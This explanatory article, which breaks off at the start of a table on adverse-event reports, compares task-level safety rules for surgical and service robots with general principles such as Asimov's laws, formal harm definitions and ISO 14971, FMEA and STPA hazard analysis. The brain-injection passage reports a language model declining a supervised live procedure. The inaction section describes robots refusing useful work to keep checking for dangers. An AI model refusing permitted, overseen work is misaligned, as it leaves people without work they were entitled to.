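# Task-level safety rules for surgical and service robots, compared with general ethical principles

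## Surgical and service robots, and the kinds of rule they can follow

A surgical robot is a computer-controlled machine that holds, positions or moves an instrument inside a patient's body. A service robot does useful work for people outside a factory. Some carry medicines and linen through hospital corridors, and others fetch things at home or help a frail person out of a chair. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* that surgeons first used a robot in 1985, for brain biopsies. They also cite figures for general surgery in which robots were used in 1.8% of operations in 2012 and 15.1% in 2018.

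Engineers can use two kinds of rule to try to keep surgical and service robots from hurting people. A task-level rule is a requirement or prohibition written for one kind of task, in terms that the robot can measure or detect, such as "keep the blade at least 2 mm from this vessel". A general principle, such as "do not injure a human being", is meant to hold for every task. Which kind a robot can follow depends a good deal on how much of the work it does by itself.

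### Three working arrangements

With the da Vinci system, made by the American company Intuitive Surgical, the surgeon sits at a console and moves two hand controls. Robotic arms at the operating table copy those movements on a smaller scale and filter out hand tremor. Engineers call this teleoperation, and the surgeon controls every movement, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*. A robot's appearance doesn't show who is making the decisions. In July 2026 a Californian university announced that a humanoid robot about 150 cm tall had removed the gallbladders of two live pigs. According to Centrum.cz's *Humanoidní robot poprvé odstranil žlučník živému praseti*, the robot made no decisions during the operations, and a surgeon sitting a few metres away steered its arms throughout.

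The surgeon and the robot can also hold the tool together. Mako, a robotic arm that Stryker sells for hip and knee replacement, carries a saw or burr that the surgeon grips and pushes through the bone. The arm lets the surgeon move the tool within the volume that the surgical plan marks for removal, and resists at the edge. A boundary or guide that exists only in software like this is called a virtual fixture, or sometimes an active constraint. *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery* describes some dental robots that work the same way, with the dentist holding the drill while the arm steadies it and constrains its motion.

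In the remaining arrangement, the robot carries out a step itself. TSolution One, an orthopaedic robot made by Think Surgical, has software that designs a plan around the patient's anatomy. The robot then mills the bone while the surgeon watches the monitor and the cutting tool. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) also describes AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a water jet once a treatment map is complete.

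Service robots fit this scheme loosely. A hospital delivery robot drives itself from the pharmacy to the ward, so it is more independent than a da Vinci, but its task is far simpler and goes well if it touches no one. A robot that lifts a patient or moves a limb in rehabilitation has to press on a body to do its job. A single label for autonomy would hide differences that *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a review of robots in clinical care, recommends reporting separately: what the robot can sense and execute, what its software can recommend, how far the work can proceed without continuous human input, and who sets the goals, approves high-risk actions and can override the machine.

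### Levels of autonomy

The field nonetheless mostly uses single labels. A level of autonomy states how much of a task a robot decides and carries out without a person directing each movement. In *Medical robotics*, Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017) noted that cars already had such levels but medical robots did not, and proposed the six in the table below. Lee and colleagues later applied an adapted version to surgical robots cleared for sale by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They screened 37,981 records from 2015 to 2023 and identified 49 robots.

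| Level | Division of work | Example from Yang and colleagues | Robots counted by Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | The robot follows the user's commands | Teleoperated robot | Outside the review |
| 1, robot assistance | A person keeps continuous control; the robot guides or assists | Surgical robot with virtual fixtures | 42, teleoperated robots included |
| 2, task autonomy | A person starts a task; the robot performs it | Suturing along a line that the surgeon indicates | 4 |
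| 3, conditional autonomy | The robot generates strategies; a person selects or approves one | Powered artificial leg that adjusts to the wearer's intended movement | 3 |
| 4, high autonomy | The robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision | "Robotic resident" | 0 |
| 5, full autonomy | The robot needs no human | Robot that performs an entire operation | 0 |

The three robots at Level 3 mill bone, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles.

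These numbers depend on definitions that specialists do not share. Yang and colleagues put a teleoperated robot at Level 0, while Lee and colleagues put it at Level 1 and keep Level 0 for operations without a robot. *Surgery 4.0* places robotic bone milling at Level 4, along with laser eye surgery, because the machine alters tissue in a programmed sequence while the surgeon only supervises. The FDA has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" since 2015 because, in its view, no cleared system has any autonomy. A level number therefore means little unless one knows which scale it comes from. It is also a poor guide to danger because, as Lee and colleagues concede, risk depends on the procedure. A Level 3 robot that harvests hair can probably do less damage than a Level 1 robot working next to the aorta.

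Autonomous soft-tissue surgery is still experimental. A robot has completed a complex procedure on experimental tissue, but surgeons still control operations in hospitals (Nordqvist, 2026, *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*). Surgeons also operate the two systems that gained US authorisation for gallbladder removal in 2026, Johnson & Johnson's Ottava (Singh, 2026, *J&J enters US robotic surgery market after device gets marketing authorization*) and Medtronic's Hugo, which received a new clearance (Medtronic, 2026). *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* reviews robots that learn by trial and error. It cites a survey of artificial intelligence in robotic operations that found mostly simulations and work on tissue outside the body, a few experiments on live pigs, and no human trial of that kind of learning. Experimental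 robots have joined sections of intestine under supervision, but *The robotic PIANO*, a review of how surgeons and robots divide the work, argues that this does not establish that a robot can manage an operation or a patient.

AquaBeam operates on soft tissue, the prostate, but its robot performs only one kind of action inside a region mapped in advance. To remove an organ, a robot must find structures, pull them aside and divide them while the tissue moves. Bone keeps its shape and can be followed by optical trackers, whereas soft organs deform and vary widely between patients. The main sensor for soft organs is the video from the endoscope, the camera inside the body. Yang, Kang and colleagues give these as the reasons abdominal robots lag behind orthopaedic ones. They expect progress to come from small subtasks, such as holding the camera steady, that a surgeon approves one at a time.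 Regulators are still gathering views. The FDA put robotically-assisted devices on its list of *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* and called a workshop, *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026), for 2 and 3 December.

### The control loop and the places for a rule

Robots at every level work in a loop of sensing, planning and moving. The software uses measurements from cameras, joint sensors and sometimes force sensors to estimate where the tool and the patient's anatomy are. If the anatomy comes from an earlier scan, the software must first align that scan with the patient's actual position, a step called registration. A human or machine planner decides what to do next. A motion controller turns that decision into motor commands, the tool moves, and the sensors measure again.

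The loop has to run fast enough for the task. For an autonomous eye-surgery robot, Yang, Kang and colleagues want the system to process and display sensor data within 80 milliseconds and begin responding within 200. The robot must also be able to withdraw its tools within 200 milliseconds, because most eye patients are only sedated and may move. This last requirement is a task-level rule because it sets a time limit, a trigger and a required action, and it would make no sense for a robot that mills a thigh bone.

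*Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (Nagy and Haidegger, 2022) presents a finer division, taken from an international technical report on medical equipment, with four functions: generating an option, selecting one, executing it and monitoring it. The surgeon at a da Vinci console does all four with the robot's help. TSolution One generates the plan and executes it, while the surgeon approves the plan and monitors its execution.

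A rule can enter this loop at several points. A rule written into the plan excludes a course of action before anything moves. For example, it can forbid the planner from scheduling a cut before a clip, or from drawing a path through a region that the surgeon has marked on the scan. A rule in the motion controller acts on each command as it passes through. A virtual fixture works at this point and applies to commands from any source, so it can restrain a surgeon's hand as well as a planner's output.

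A runtime monitor can also enforce a rule. This is a separate program that checks the robot's actions as it works and intervenes when the robot is about to break a rule. The monitor usually puts the robot into a safe state, one that adds no further risk. The safe state depends on the task, so a delivery robot can stop, but a robot holding a clamp on a bleeding vessel should not let go.

The last place for a rule is the instructions to a learned policy, a controller trained from demonstrations or trial and error rather than programmed step by step. Some learned policies accept commands in ordinary language, so a designer can add "stay away from the artery." This instruction influences the robot's movements but, unlike a check in the motion controller, does not compare each one with a limit.

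An experiment on a mouse shows several of these kinds of rule at once. NDTV's *An AI Agent Just Performed A Brain Operation*, which relies on the account of Exin Therapeutics' own chief executive, reports that a team at the company connected an AI agent (a language model that can issue commands to other software) to a motorised surgical rig and had it inject a gene therapy into the animal's brain. The team assigned the opening of the skull to a human surgeon instead of the agent. A veterinarian approved every irreversible step and held a switch that could cut power to the motors. Some of the restraint came from the language models themselves, as one that the team tried completed a rehearsal with water and graph paper but declined the live procedure.

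At one point the calculated target on one axis was 34 mm, outside the rig's range of 30 mm, and a safety check blocked the movement. Someone had moved the rig by hand during a pause, so the controller no longer had its true position. If the same fault had produced a target of 29 mm, a range check alone would have allowed the movement, because a rule about position depends on an accurate estimate of the robot's position.

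### Constraints, objectives and duties

A constraint forbids something outright. An objective asks for as much of something as possible. The same concern can take either form, and the robot will behave differently. Let *u* be the next movement, *J(u)* the cost that the robot tries to keep low, and *d(u)* the distance in millimetres between blade and vessel after the movement. As a constraint, the 2 mm rule tells the robot to choose the *u* with the lowest *J(u)* among those for which *d(u)* ≥ 2. As part of the objective, it becomes a penalty, and the robot chooses the *u* with the lowest value of

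*J(u)* + *w* · max(0, 2 − *d(u)*),

where the designer sets the weight *w*. Suppose that *J* counts the cubic millimetres of diseased tissue left behind and *w* is 10. Coming 1 mm too close then adds 10 to the cost, and the robot will do it whenever the cut removes more than 10 extra cubic millimetres. Under the constraint no amount of removed tissue buys that millimetre.

A robot can satisfy a constraint such as "never cut within 2 mm of the vessel" by never moving, so it also needs an objective. Two constraints can also conflict and leave no permitted movement, so someone must decide beforehand which one takes priority or what the safe state is.

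Some safety rules apply to people rather than to the machine. A robot's controller can evaluate "Stop the saw at the boundary", but "Test the saw on bone before selling it" is a duty that only the manufacturer can fulfil. *The robotic PIANO* calls for each automated function to have a declared operating domain, known failure modes, a handover plan and an accountable supervisor, and nearly all of that is work for people. Current regulation also tends to rely on people. According to Lee and colleagues, cleared robots at Levels 2 and 3 limit risk by having the surgeon review the automated actions and decide which ones the robot should execute, but they doubt that this will be enough for more autonomous machines.

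### The Three Laws of Robotics

The best-known general principles for robots are Isaac Asimov's Three Laws, which he set out together in the 1942 short story "Runaround". In paraphrase, a robot must not injure a human being or let one come to harm by failing to act. It must obey human orders, unless obeying would break the first law. It must also protect its own existence, unless that would break either of the other two. In later novels, Asimov added a higher law that forbids harm to humanity as a whole.

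Asimov's first law makes two different demands. The ban on injuring people is a constraint that a robot can satisfy by standing still. The clause about failing to act requires the robot to notice danger from any source and step in. The other two laws have exception clauses, "unless" conditions that suspend a rule in stated circumstances, and these put the laws in a strict order. Asimov later remarked that the laws apply to every tool, and that hammers have handles because a tool must be safe to use. On that reading, the first law is a duty of the tool's maker.

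### An example: removing a gallbladder

The gallbladder is a small sac under the liver that stores bile. Yang, Kang and colleagues report that surgeons in the United States remove more than 750,000 a year, many of them by laparoscopy, which uses long instruments and a camera passed through small cuts in the abdomen.

The surgeon first has the gallbladder pulled up and away from the liver, then clears the tissue around the gallbladder's neck to expose the cystic duct, which carries bile in and out of it, and the cystic artery, which supplies it with blood. The surgeon then confirms the "critical view of safety", a checkpoint that protects the bile ducts from injury, and closes the duct and the artery with clips before cutting them. Last, the surgeon frees the gallbladder from the liver and takes it out. Cutting before the clips are in place lets bile or blood escape into the abdomen. Clips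 on the wrong duct can block the flow of bile from the liver itself, even if they are placed neatly.

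## Why "do not harm" is not an instruction a robot can carry out

"Do not harm the patient" covers every error in the gallbladder operation, from a clip on the wrong duct to a cut made too soon. Surgeons can work from that principle because years of training have taught them what counts as an error. A robot's controller has only its measurements and its program. The argument that it cannot take the principle as an instruction has four premises:

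1. A controller can act only on conditions that it can evaluate, in time, from its sensors and models.
2. "Harm" is not such a condition until someone defines it for the procedure.
3. Surgery wounds people in order to heal them. A ban without exceptions therefore forbids surgery, and a ban on net harm requires the robot to forecast outcomes and weigh them.
4. The duty not to allow harm through inaction has no natural limit.

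If these premises hold, the principle can guide a robot's designers but cannot by itself direct the robot. The first premise largely describes how controllers work. Computer scientists have challenged the second and third more, by defining harm in terms that software can calculate.

### What a controller can measure

When a surgical robot makes an incision, its sensors can measure the blade's position, its speed and the force on it, and the software can compare each number with a limit. The same cut made in an assault would produce the same numbers. Whether a cut is harmful depends on why it was made and what happens afterwards, which the sensors don't measure. Similarly, a clip grips equally firmly on the right duct or the wrong one, so measuring its grip wouldn't reveal the mistake.

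Designers can choose something measurable to stand in for harm, but then the robot follows the substitute. In CRASAR's *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics*, Robin Murphy, a roboticist who works on rescue robots, recalls a researcher telling the press that a robot obeyed Asimov's First Law because it avoided people, when it actually avoided heat sources, which include people. A robot like that would also steer around a radiator, and it might run into someone whose thick coat hid their body heat.

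Better perception weakens this objection. A camera with good recognition software can distinguish a person from a radiator, and some language models can assess a described action against written principles (covered in a later section). Time is still a constraint, though. The eye-surgery robot described earlier has 200 milliseconds to withdraw its tools. Software that takes several seconds to assess whether a movement is harmful could review a plan before the operation, but not each movement during it. Even a robot that recognised every organ perfectly would still need a way to tell which changes to them count as harm.

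### A First Law for planning software

In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) tried to supply that knowledge in a general form. They worked with planning software, which searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the present state of the world to a goal. In one of their examples, a construction robot ordered to fill a pothole does so but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. They defined two kinds of condition to rule out such plans.

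The first is "dont-disturb". Let *C* be a statement about the world, such as "the drawer is closed". Let *W*₀ be the state of the world at the start and *Wⱼ* the state after the *j*th action in a plan of *n* actions. The plan satisfies dont-disturb(*C*) if, for every *j* from 1 to *n*,

if *C* is true in *W*₀, then *C* is true in *Wⱼ*.

If *C* covers a class of things, such as all files on a disk, the test applies to each of them separately. The robot has no duty to repair what was wrong at the start.

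The second condition, "restore", applies only at the end. Where *G* is the goal, a plan satisfies restore(*C*) if

whenever *C* is true in *W*₀, either *C* is true in *Wₙ* or *G* requires *C* to be false.

A robot under restore("the drawer is closed") may open the drawer as long as it closes it again. A dont-disturb condition overrides the goal, so the robot must refuse an order it can carry out only by breaking one. The goal overrides a restore condition.

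Before the planner adds an action, it compares the action's listed effects with every dont-disturb condition. If it finds a conflict, it has four possible responses:

- **Disavow:** the effect was already true at the start, so the planner can ignore the conflict.
- **Confront:** the effect occurs only in certain circumstances, and the planner makes sure that they are absent.
- **Evade:** the planner arranges for the condition to remain true despite the effect.
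- **Refuse:** the planner drops the action and looks for another way to the goal.

Suppose a user tells the software to free disk space but forbids it to delete files that have no backup. If the planner considers deleting such a file, it must either back it up first or leave it alone. Comparing an action's effects with the forbidden condition is quick, because the time required grows only in proportion to the number of effects times the length of the condition.

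This method can do more for surgery than the second premise might suggest. Suppose *C* is "the cystic artery is not bleeding", and the planner's description of cutting includes the effect "if the artery has no clip, it bleeds". The planner would confront the conflict by adding a clip before the cut, and so derive a surgical rule from a more general one. But someone would first have to choose bleeding as the condition and specify when a cut causes it.

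The choice of *C* also determines what happens in hard cases. With dont-disturb("all tissue is intact"), the planner cannot make the first incision. With restore("the skin is closed"), it can make the incision but must plan to close it. An amputation also satisfies restore("the leg is attached"), because the rule makes an exception when the goal requires the leg to be gone. The same exception would allow the removal of the wrong leg if the order named that leg.

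The planner needs a list of conditions and a full description of what each action does. It also needs complete and correct knowledge of the starting state, and its own actions must be fully predictable and the only source of change. Surgery does not meet this last requirement, because patients breathe, bleed and react to drugs. Weld and Etzioni list the assumptions of complete information and a static world among their open problems, and they do not claim to have found the right way to formalise the First Law. Their method can use definitions of harm, but designers still have to write them.

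### Weighing a wound against a cure

A ban on every injury forbids an amputation even when the patient will die without it. The obvious fix is to forbid only net harm, so that the robot must not leave the patient worse off, but we then have to decide what to compare the patient's condition with. Under the counterfactual comparative account, a common answer in philosophy, an action harms someone if that person would have been better off without it.

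Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this account into a formula. Let *a* be the action taken, *x* the circumstances and *y* the outcome. Let *ā* be a default action for comparison, such as giving no treatment. The utility *U* is a number for how good a result is for the patient. For a finite set of outcomes, the harm is

*h(a, x, y)* = Σ *P(Y_ā = y\* | a, x, y)* · max(0, *U(ā, x, y\*)* − *U(a, x, y)*),

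where the sum runs over every outcome *y\** that the default action could have produced. For each one, the formula takes the probability that this same patient would have had that outcome, given what actually happened. It multiplies that probability by the amount by which the patient would have been better off. An outcome that would have been worse counts as zero, so it cannot cancel harm elsewhere in the sum. A matching formula measures benefit.

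The paper illustrates this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an allergic reaction. To calculate the harm, the paper assumes that three independent traits determine what happens to each patient. Half of patients are robust enough to recover untreated, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2.

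Under treatment 1, patients die if they are both resistant and not robust, a share of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. All of them would have died anyway. Under treatment 2, the allergic patients die, also a share of 0.2. But half of them are robust and would have lived without treatment, a share of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 of all patients. If survival has a utility of 1 and death 0, the expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2.

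| Per 100 patients | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recover | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| Die | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Recover, but would have died untreated | 0 | 30 | 40 |
| Die, but would have lived untreated | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Software that compares only recovery rates would rate the two treatments equally. Richens and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from the utility and maximise *U* − *λh*, where the designer chooses *λ*. In the example, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1*λ*, so treatment 1 scores higher whenever *λ* is above zero.

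They also applied the method to a model of the drug aripiprazole, built from clinical trial data. A dose slightly below the one with the greatest average effect reduced the calculated harm by 90% and the effect by only 2%. This is a serious answer to the third premise because it shows that a machine can weigh harm against benefit when it has the right inputs.

Those inputs are a utility, a default action and a causal model, which describes how actions and patients' traits produce outcomes. The causal model is the hardest to get, because a trial can show how many patients recover with and without a treatment, but no patient both receives the treatment and goes without it. Based on trial results alone, the share of patients who die with a treatment but would have lived without it could be as high as the share who recover untreated or the share who die treated, whichever is smaller. For both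 treatments, this ceiling is 0.2, the smaller of 0.5 and 0.2. The trial results therefore cannot show which treatment is harmless, and the two harm figures, 0 and 0.1, differ only because of the assumptions about robustness, resistance and allergy.

A robot could use the upper bound instead of the true figure. This would be safe, but the robot might then reject good treatments. The paper concedes that accurate causal models are unlikely to be available in complex domains, and soft-tissue surgery is surely one.

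The harm done by an amputation depends heavily on the other two inputs. Suppose that full recovery has a utility of 1, life without the leg 0.7 and death 0. If the patient would have died without an operation, the harm is max(0, 0 − 0.7), which is 0. If the infection would have cleared up without surgery, the harm is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. If the default is instead a different operation that would have saved the leg, the amputation does harm of 0.3 even to the patient who would have died untreated. Someone has to choose both the utility of life without the leg and the alternative to compare the amputation with.

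The first incision has no fixed score, since the harm it does depends on the rest of the operation. The paper sketches an extension to sequences of decisions, but the controller would need a forecast of the whole operation before it could score the first incision.

### The dispute over the baseline

Researchers who agree that harm needs a causal definition disagree about what to compare an outcome with. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) use a default utility, a level of well-being that the person could expect, instead of a default action. On their definition, an action harms someone if the outcome is below that level and taking the action rather than some alternative caused that outcome rather than a better one.

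Critics of default actions give the example of a doctor who prescribes the standard medicine to a patient, who then has a very rare and severe allergic reaction. If the default action is to follow the clinical guidelines, the doctor took it. The calculation then compares the prescription with itself and gives zero harm, although the medicine clearly harmed the patient. Richens and colleagues answer that a default action is only a baseline and implies no approval. Comparing the prescription with no treatment shows the harm.

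Richens and colleagues reply with a counterexample of their own. A soldier is drowning while his officer stands on the bank. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier dies, as he would have either way. According to Richens and colleagues, the rival definition implies that the officer harmed the soldier.

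Neither side claims to derive the baseline from its mathematics. Beckers and colleagues describe a hospital that uses software to look for brain tumours. The software is more accurate than human doctors overall, but it misses an operable tumour that a human would probably have found, and the patient dies. The family compares the death with what a human diagnosis would have achieved. The hospital compares it with what could have happened under its policy of using the software, which it considers the best policy available. Beckers and colleagues treat this as a disagreement about the right baseline and don't try to settle it. They take the same approach to whether a doctor who ends the life of a patient in great pain does harm. A robot needs such questions answered before it starts.

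Their definition can also be slow to apply, because no known method for deciding whether an action did harm stays fast as the number of variables grows. They expect this to matter little in practice, because the relevant models should be small enough to check every possibility. Richens and colleagues doubt this, since even their drug-dose model has continuous quantities and therefore infinitely many possibilities.

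Some philosophers would drop the concept of harm altogether. Beckers and colleagues quote Ben Bradley, who called it a "Frankensteinian jumble" and wanted to replace it with better-behaved notions. An engineer who replaces "harm" with "bleeding" or "damage to the bile duct" does something similar on a small scale.

### Harm through inaction

Weld and Etzioni considered adding the First Law's clause about inaction by extending their conditions from the robot's own actions to those of other people, but they saw several problems. Because the software does not have access to other people's goals, it might tidy up around someone who is still working. They also expected users to find the interventions extremely annoying. Finally, a robot with incomplete information might turn down useful work and spend all its time checking for preventable dangers.

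A hospital delivery robot would have this difficulty on every trip. Someone in one of the rooms it passes may be about to fall, and the First Law ranks above the order to deliver the medicine. The robot could always do more to check for such dangers, so it could never safely resume its delivery.

Human duties to help have limits, but those limits come from the role a person has been given, and the words "through inaction" do not contain them. Richens and colleagues show how their formula can represent such limits. When a bystander with no duty of care leaves a patient untreated, the natural default is no treatment, and the calculated harm is zero. When a doctor does the same although clinical guidelines require treatment 1, the default is treatment 1 and the expected harm is above zero. Designers could set a similar limit for a robot, based on the role people have given it.

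Asimov's robots must disregard an order that would let someone come to harm, so a robot surgeon under the First Law would have to operate on a patient who refuses treatment. An article in The Conversation gives a milder example, in which an elderly person wants to take a steep walk and accepts the risk of a fall. A care robot that respects this choice breaks the First Law. According to the article, everyone, robots included, should respect a competent adult's decision as long as it leads only to minor injury. This doesn't settle whether a robot should respect a patient's refusal of a life-saving operation.

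The counterfactual definition of harm works better here than the First Law, because it can use the patient's preferences as the utility. If the patient would rather live with the disease than have the operation, the operation counts as harm. However, the robot would need those preferences as input, and if it predicted that the patient would later be glad of the operation, the calculation could favour operating anyway. Medical ethics gives a competent patient's refusal more weight than this calculation does. A rule such as "do not begin without recorded consent" is easier for a machine to follow, because the software can check whether the record exists. The doctor still has to judge whether the patient understood what they were agreeing to.

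### Rules for the people responsible

The same principles make more sense as duties for people. *I, Robotic Surgeon* (Spillman and Sade, 2014), an article in the American Medical Association's ethics journal, applies the Three Laws to robotic surgery by treating the surgeon as the autonomous agent. The First Law then becomes nonmaleficence, the doctor's duty not to cause harm intentionally.

Spillman and Sade use the First Law to examine the training of new surgeons. Trainees who spend time on robotic hysterectomy, the removal of the womb with a robot, may get too little practice in traditional techniques, which could harm their patients. But if robotic surgery is a major advance, leaving it out of the training could harm future patients through inaction. Spillman and Sade leave both questions open because the data that could answer them did not exist, so even experienced doctors could not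 tell from the First Law what to do.

The other two laws fit less well. Spillman and Sade turn the law about obeying orders into a duty to report malfunctions to the manufacturer, the hospital's risk managers and, after serious events, the FDA. They turn the law about self-protection into a warning about the financial pressure on surgeons to use expensive robots.

In 2009, Murphy and David Woods, who studies how people work with automation, proposed three replacement laws. The first forbids people to deploy a robot unless the whole system of humans and robot meets the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. The second requires a robot to respond to people in a way that suits their roles. The third gives the robot enough independence to protect itself, as long as it can pass control smoothly to someone else.

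The last two of Murphy and Woods's three laws still concern what the robot does, but they require abilities that engineers can build and test: responding to people according to their roles and transferring control smoothly. Murphy and Woods were particularly concerned about handovers because abrupt transfers of control between people and automation had contributed to past failures. They also wanted robots to carry recorders, like aircraft black boxes, so that investigators could reconstruct the events before an accident. They thought the medical-device industry already took such duties more seriously than mobile robotics researchers did. They cite a university team that sent a self-driving car across the United States in 1995 without all the necessary permits and had to stop in Kansas.

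In Britain, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and its counterpart for the arts and humanities convened a group of specialists in 2010 to consider rules for robots. The group posted the EPSRC principles online in 2011 and formally published them in 2017 as *Principles of robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues). It rejected Asimov's laws partly on practical grounds, because a robot cannot know all the ways a person might come to harm. Its main objection was that the laws address robots as if they were people, when any law should apply to the humans who design and use them.

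The group wrote five rules of its own:

1. Nobody should design a robot solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security.
2. Humans are the responsible agents, and they should design and operate robots to comply with existing law, including the law on privacy.
3. Robots are products, and their makers should use design processes that assure safety and security.
4. Makers should not use the appearance of emotions or intentions to exploit vulnerable users.
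5. It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

The third rule subjects robots to the kind of published standards and pre-sale tests that already cover household appliances and toys. Boden and colleagues apply the second rule to a care robot that collects information about a frail person day and night and sends it to a hospital. They make the designers responsible for balancing the medical benefit against the person's privacy and right to control their own life, which includes refusing treatment. The designers can limit how long the system keeps the data and provide an off-switch.

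BS 8611, a British standard on the ethical design of robots, incorporated the five principles in 2016. Boden and colleagues deliberately kept them general and did not intend them as hard-and-fast laws. The maker of a surgical robot can accept all five and still not know how close the blade may come to the bile duct. To find out, the maker has to study what can go wrong in that particular operation.

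## How a hazard becomes a written rule

Manufacturers of medical devices study hazards under ISO 14971, an international risk management standard whose third edition dates from 2019. The standard applies to thermometers as well as surgical robots, so it doesn't cover hazards specific to one kind of surgery, such as injury to a bile duct. It sets out the steps a manufacturer follows to identify the dangers of its own device, decide which are too great, and reduce them. Many task-level rules begin as entries in the file that records this work.

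In ISO 14971, harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a possible source of harm, and risk is the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. The standard uses the term "hazardous situation" for circumstances in which a hazard can reach someone. For example, a hot blade is a hazard even in its holder, and it creates a hazardous situation when it lies against the bowel.

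### From intended use to remaining risk

A company might be developing a robot that frees the gallbladder from the liver by itself while a surgeon supervises. The robot uses a cautery hook, a thin metal hook that burns through tissue with an electric current. The company first writes down the intended use: which operation, which patients, who supervises and in what kind of operating room. It also lists the misuse it can reasonably foresee, such as a surgeon using the robot on a patient whose scarring from earlier operations makes them unsuitable.

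Next, the company lists the hazards, such as heat, electricity, moving parts and misleading information on the screen. For each one, it traces how events could lead to harm. For example, the camera could move so that the hook is out of view while the current is on, and the hook could then touch the bowel and burn it. Surgeons can miss the burn during the operation, and the bowel may leak days later and cause a life-threatening infection.

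The company then estimates the risk. Guidance published alongside the standard splits the probability of harm into two factors:

*P* = *P*₁ × *P*₂,

where *P*₁ is the probability that the hazardous situation arises and *P*₂ the probability that it then leads to harm. Suppose that the live hook leaves the picture in 1 operation in 100, and that 1 in 500 of those episodes ends in a bowel burn. *P* is then 1 in 50,000. The guidance gives an example of a scale on which "frequent" means at least 1 in 1,000 and "improbable" less than 1 in a million. On that scale the burn is "occasional", the middle of five levels.

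These estimates are least reliable for software. Engineers can measure how quickly a motor wears out, but a programming mistake has the same effect every time the same circumstances arise, and usually nobody knows how often that will happen. When manufacturers cannot estimate a probability, the guidance lets them judge the risk by severity alone.

If the risk is higher than the company's own criteria allow, the company must reduce it. ISO 14971 gives an order of preference:

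1. Make the design itself safe, for instance by using an instrument that does not burn.
2. Add a protective measure, such as a rule in the controller that switches the current off when the hook leaves the picture.
3. Give users information and, where appropriate, training.

Cold scissors would remove the risk of a burn but let small vessels bleed, so the company in this example chooses the protective measure. It must check that the rule is in the software and that it works. If the rule cuts *P*₁ from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, *P* falls to 1 in 500,000, which is "remote" on the example scale. The severity does not change, because a burn that happens despite the rule is as bad as before.

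The company then evaluates the remaining risk. It must also look for dangers that the rule itself creates, such as the current shutting off while the hook is sealing a bleeding vessel. If the remaining risk is still too high and reducing it further is impracticable, the company can weigh it against the medical benefit. After the robot goes on sale, the standard requires the company to collect reports from users and reopen the analysis when they reveal something new.

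### Two ways to look for hazards

ISO 14971 lets the manufacturer choose how to find hazards. In one common method, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the parts of the machine and ask how each could fail, what would happen and how anyone would notice. For the cautery hook, one entry would be a crack in the insulation around the shaft, which could let current leak into adjacent tissue while the surgeon watches the tip.

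Many companies score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores to decide which failures to deal with first. The product can mislead, because a fatal failure that seldom happens (10 × 2 × 3) and a trivial one that happens constantly (2 × 10 × 3) might both score 60. The scores are only rankings, so a severity of 10 doesn't mean five times the harm of a severity of 2.

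FMEA also starts from things that break, and a robot can hurt someone with every part in working order. The motors may move the hook exactly as commanded and the generator may deliver exactly the current requested, at a moment when the camera is looking elsewhere. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find dangers of this kind. An STPA analysis has four steps:

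1. Decide which losses to prevent and which states of the whole system could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure: who or what gives commands, to what, and with what feedback.
3. Ask of each command when it would be unsafe.
4. Work out how each unsafe command could come about.

The third step uses a fixed set of questions, which the table applies to the command "apply current to the hook".

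| How the command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | A small vessel bleeds and the robot does not seal it |
| The controller gives it in the wrong circumstances | The hook is outside the camera's view |
| The controller gives it too early, too late or out of order | The robot has not yet lifted the tissue clear of the bile duct |
| The command lasts too long or stops too soon | The tissue parts, and the live hook springs against the liver |

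An engineer turns each row into a first draft of a rule by negating it. The second row becomes "the robot must not apply current while the hook is outside the camera's view". In the fourth step, the engineers look for causes. An assistant may have moved the camera, the software may have mistaken another instrument for the hook, or the picture may have frozen. FMEA could easily miss the first cause because an assistant can move the camera without any part breaking.

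The *STPA Handbook* (2018), by Leveson and John Thomas, reports that in the comparisons made so far, STPA found every cause that older methods found and many more, often involving software. Leveson and Thomas are promoting their own method, and a longer list of causes isn't necessarily better. STPA also doesn't estimate probabilities. ISO 14971 requires a risk estimate, so a manufacturer that uses STPA still has to judge how likely each danger is. STPA and FMEA work well together because STPA identifies unsafe commands and FMEA identifies component failures such as cracked insulation.

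In *Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems* (2015), computer engineer Homa Alemzadeh and colleagues, including Leveson, applied STPA to the RAVEN II, an open-source surgical research robot that a person operates from a console. They then inserted faults into its control software to test how it would respond to the dangerous scenarios they had identified. They took representative scenarios from accidents in real operating rooms.

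### What adverse-event reports contain

The reports of those accidents came from MAUDE, the FDA's public database of problems with medical devices. In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2016), Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues analysed 10,624 reports on robotic systems for minimally invasive surgery, dated from January 2000 to December 2013.

| Type of report | Number | Share of all reports |
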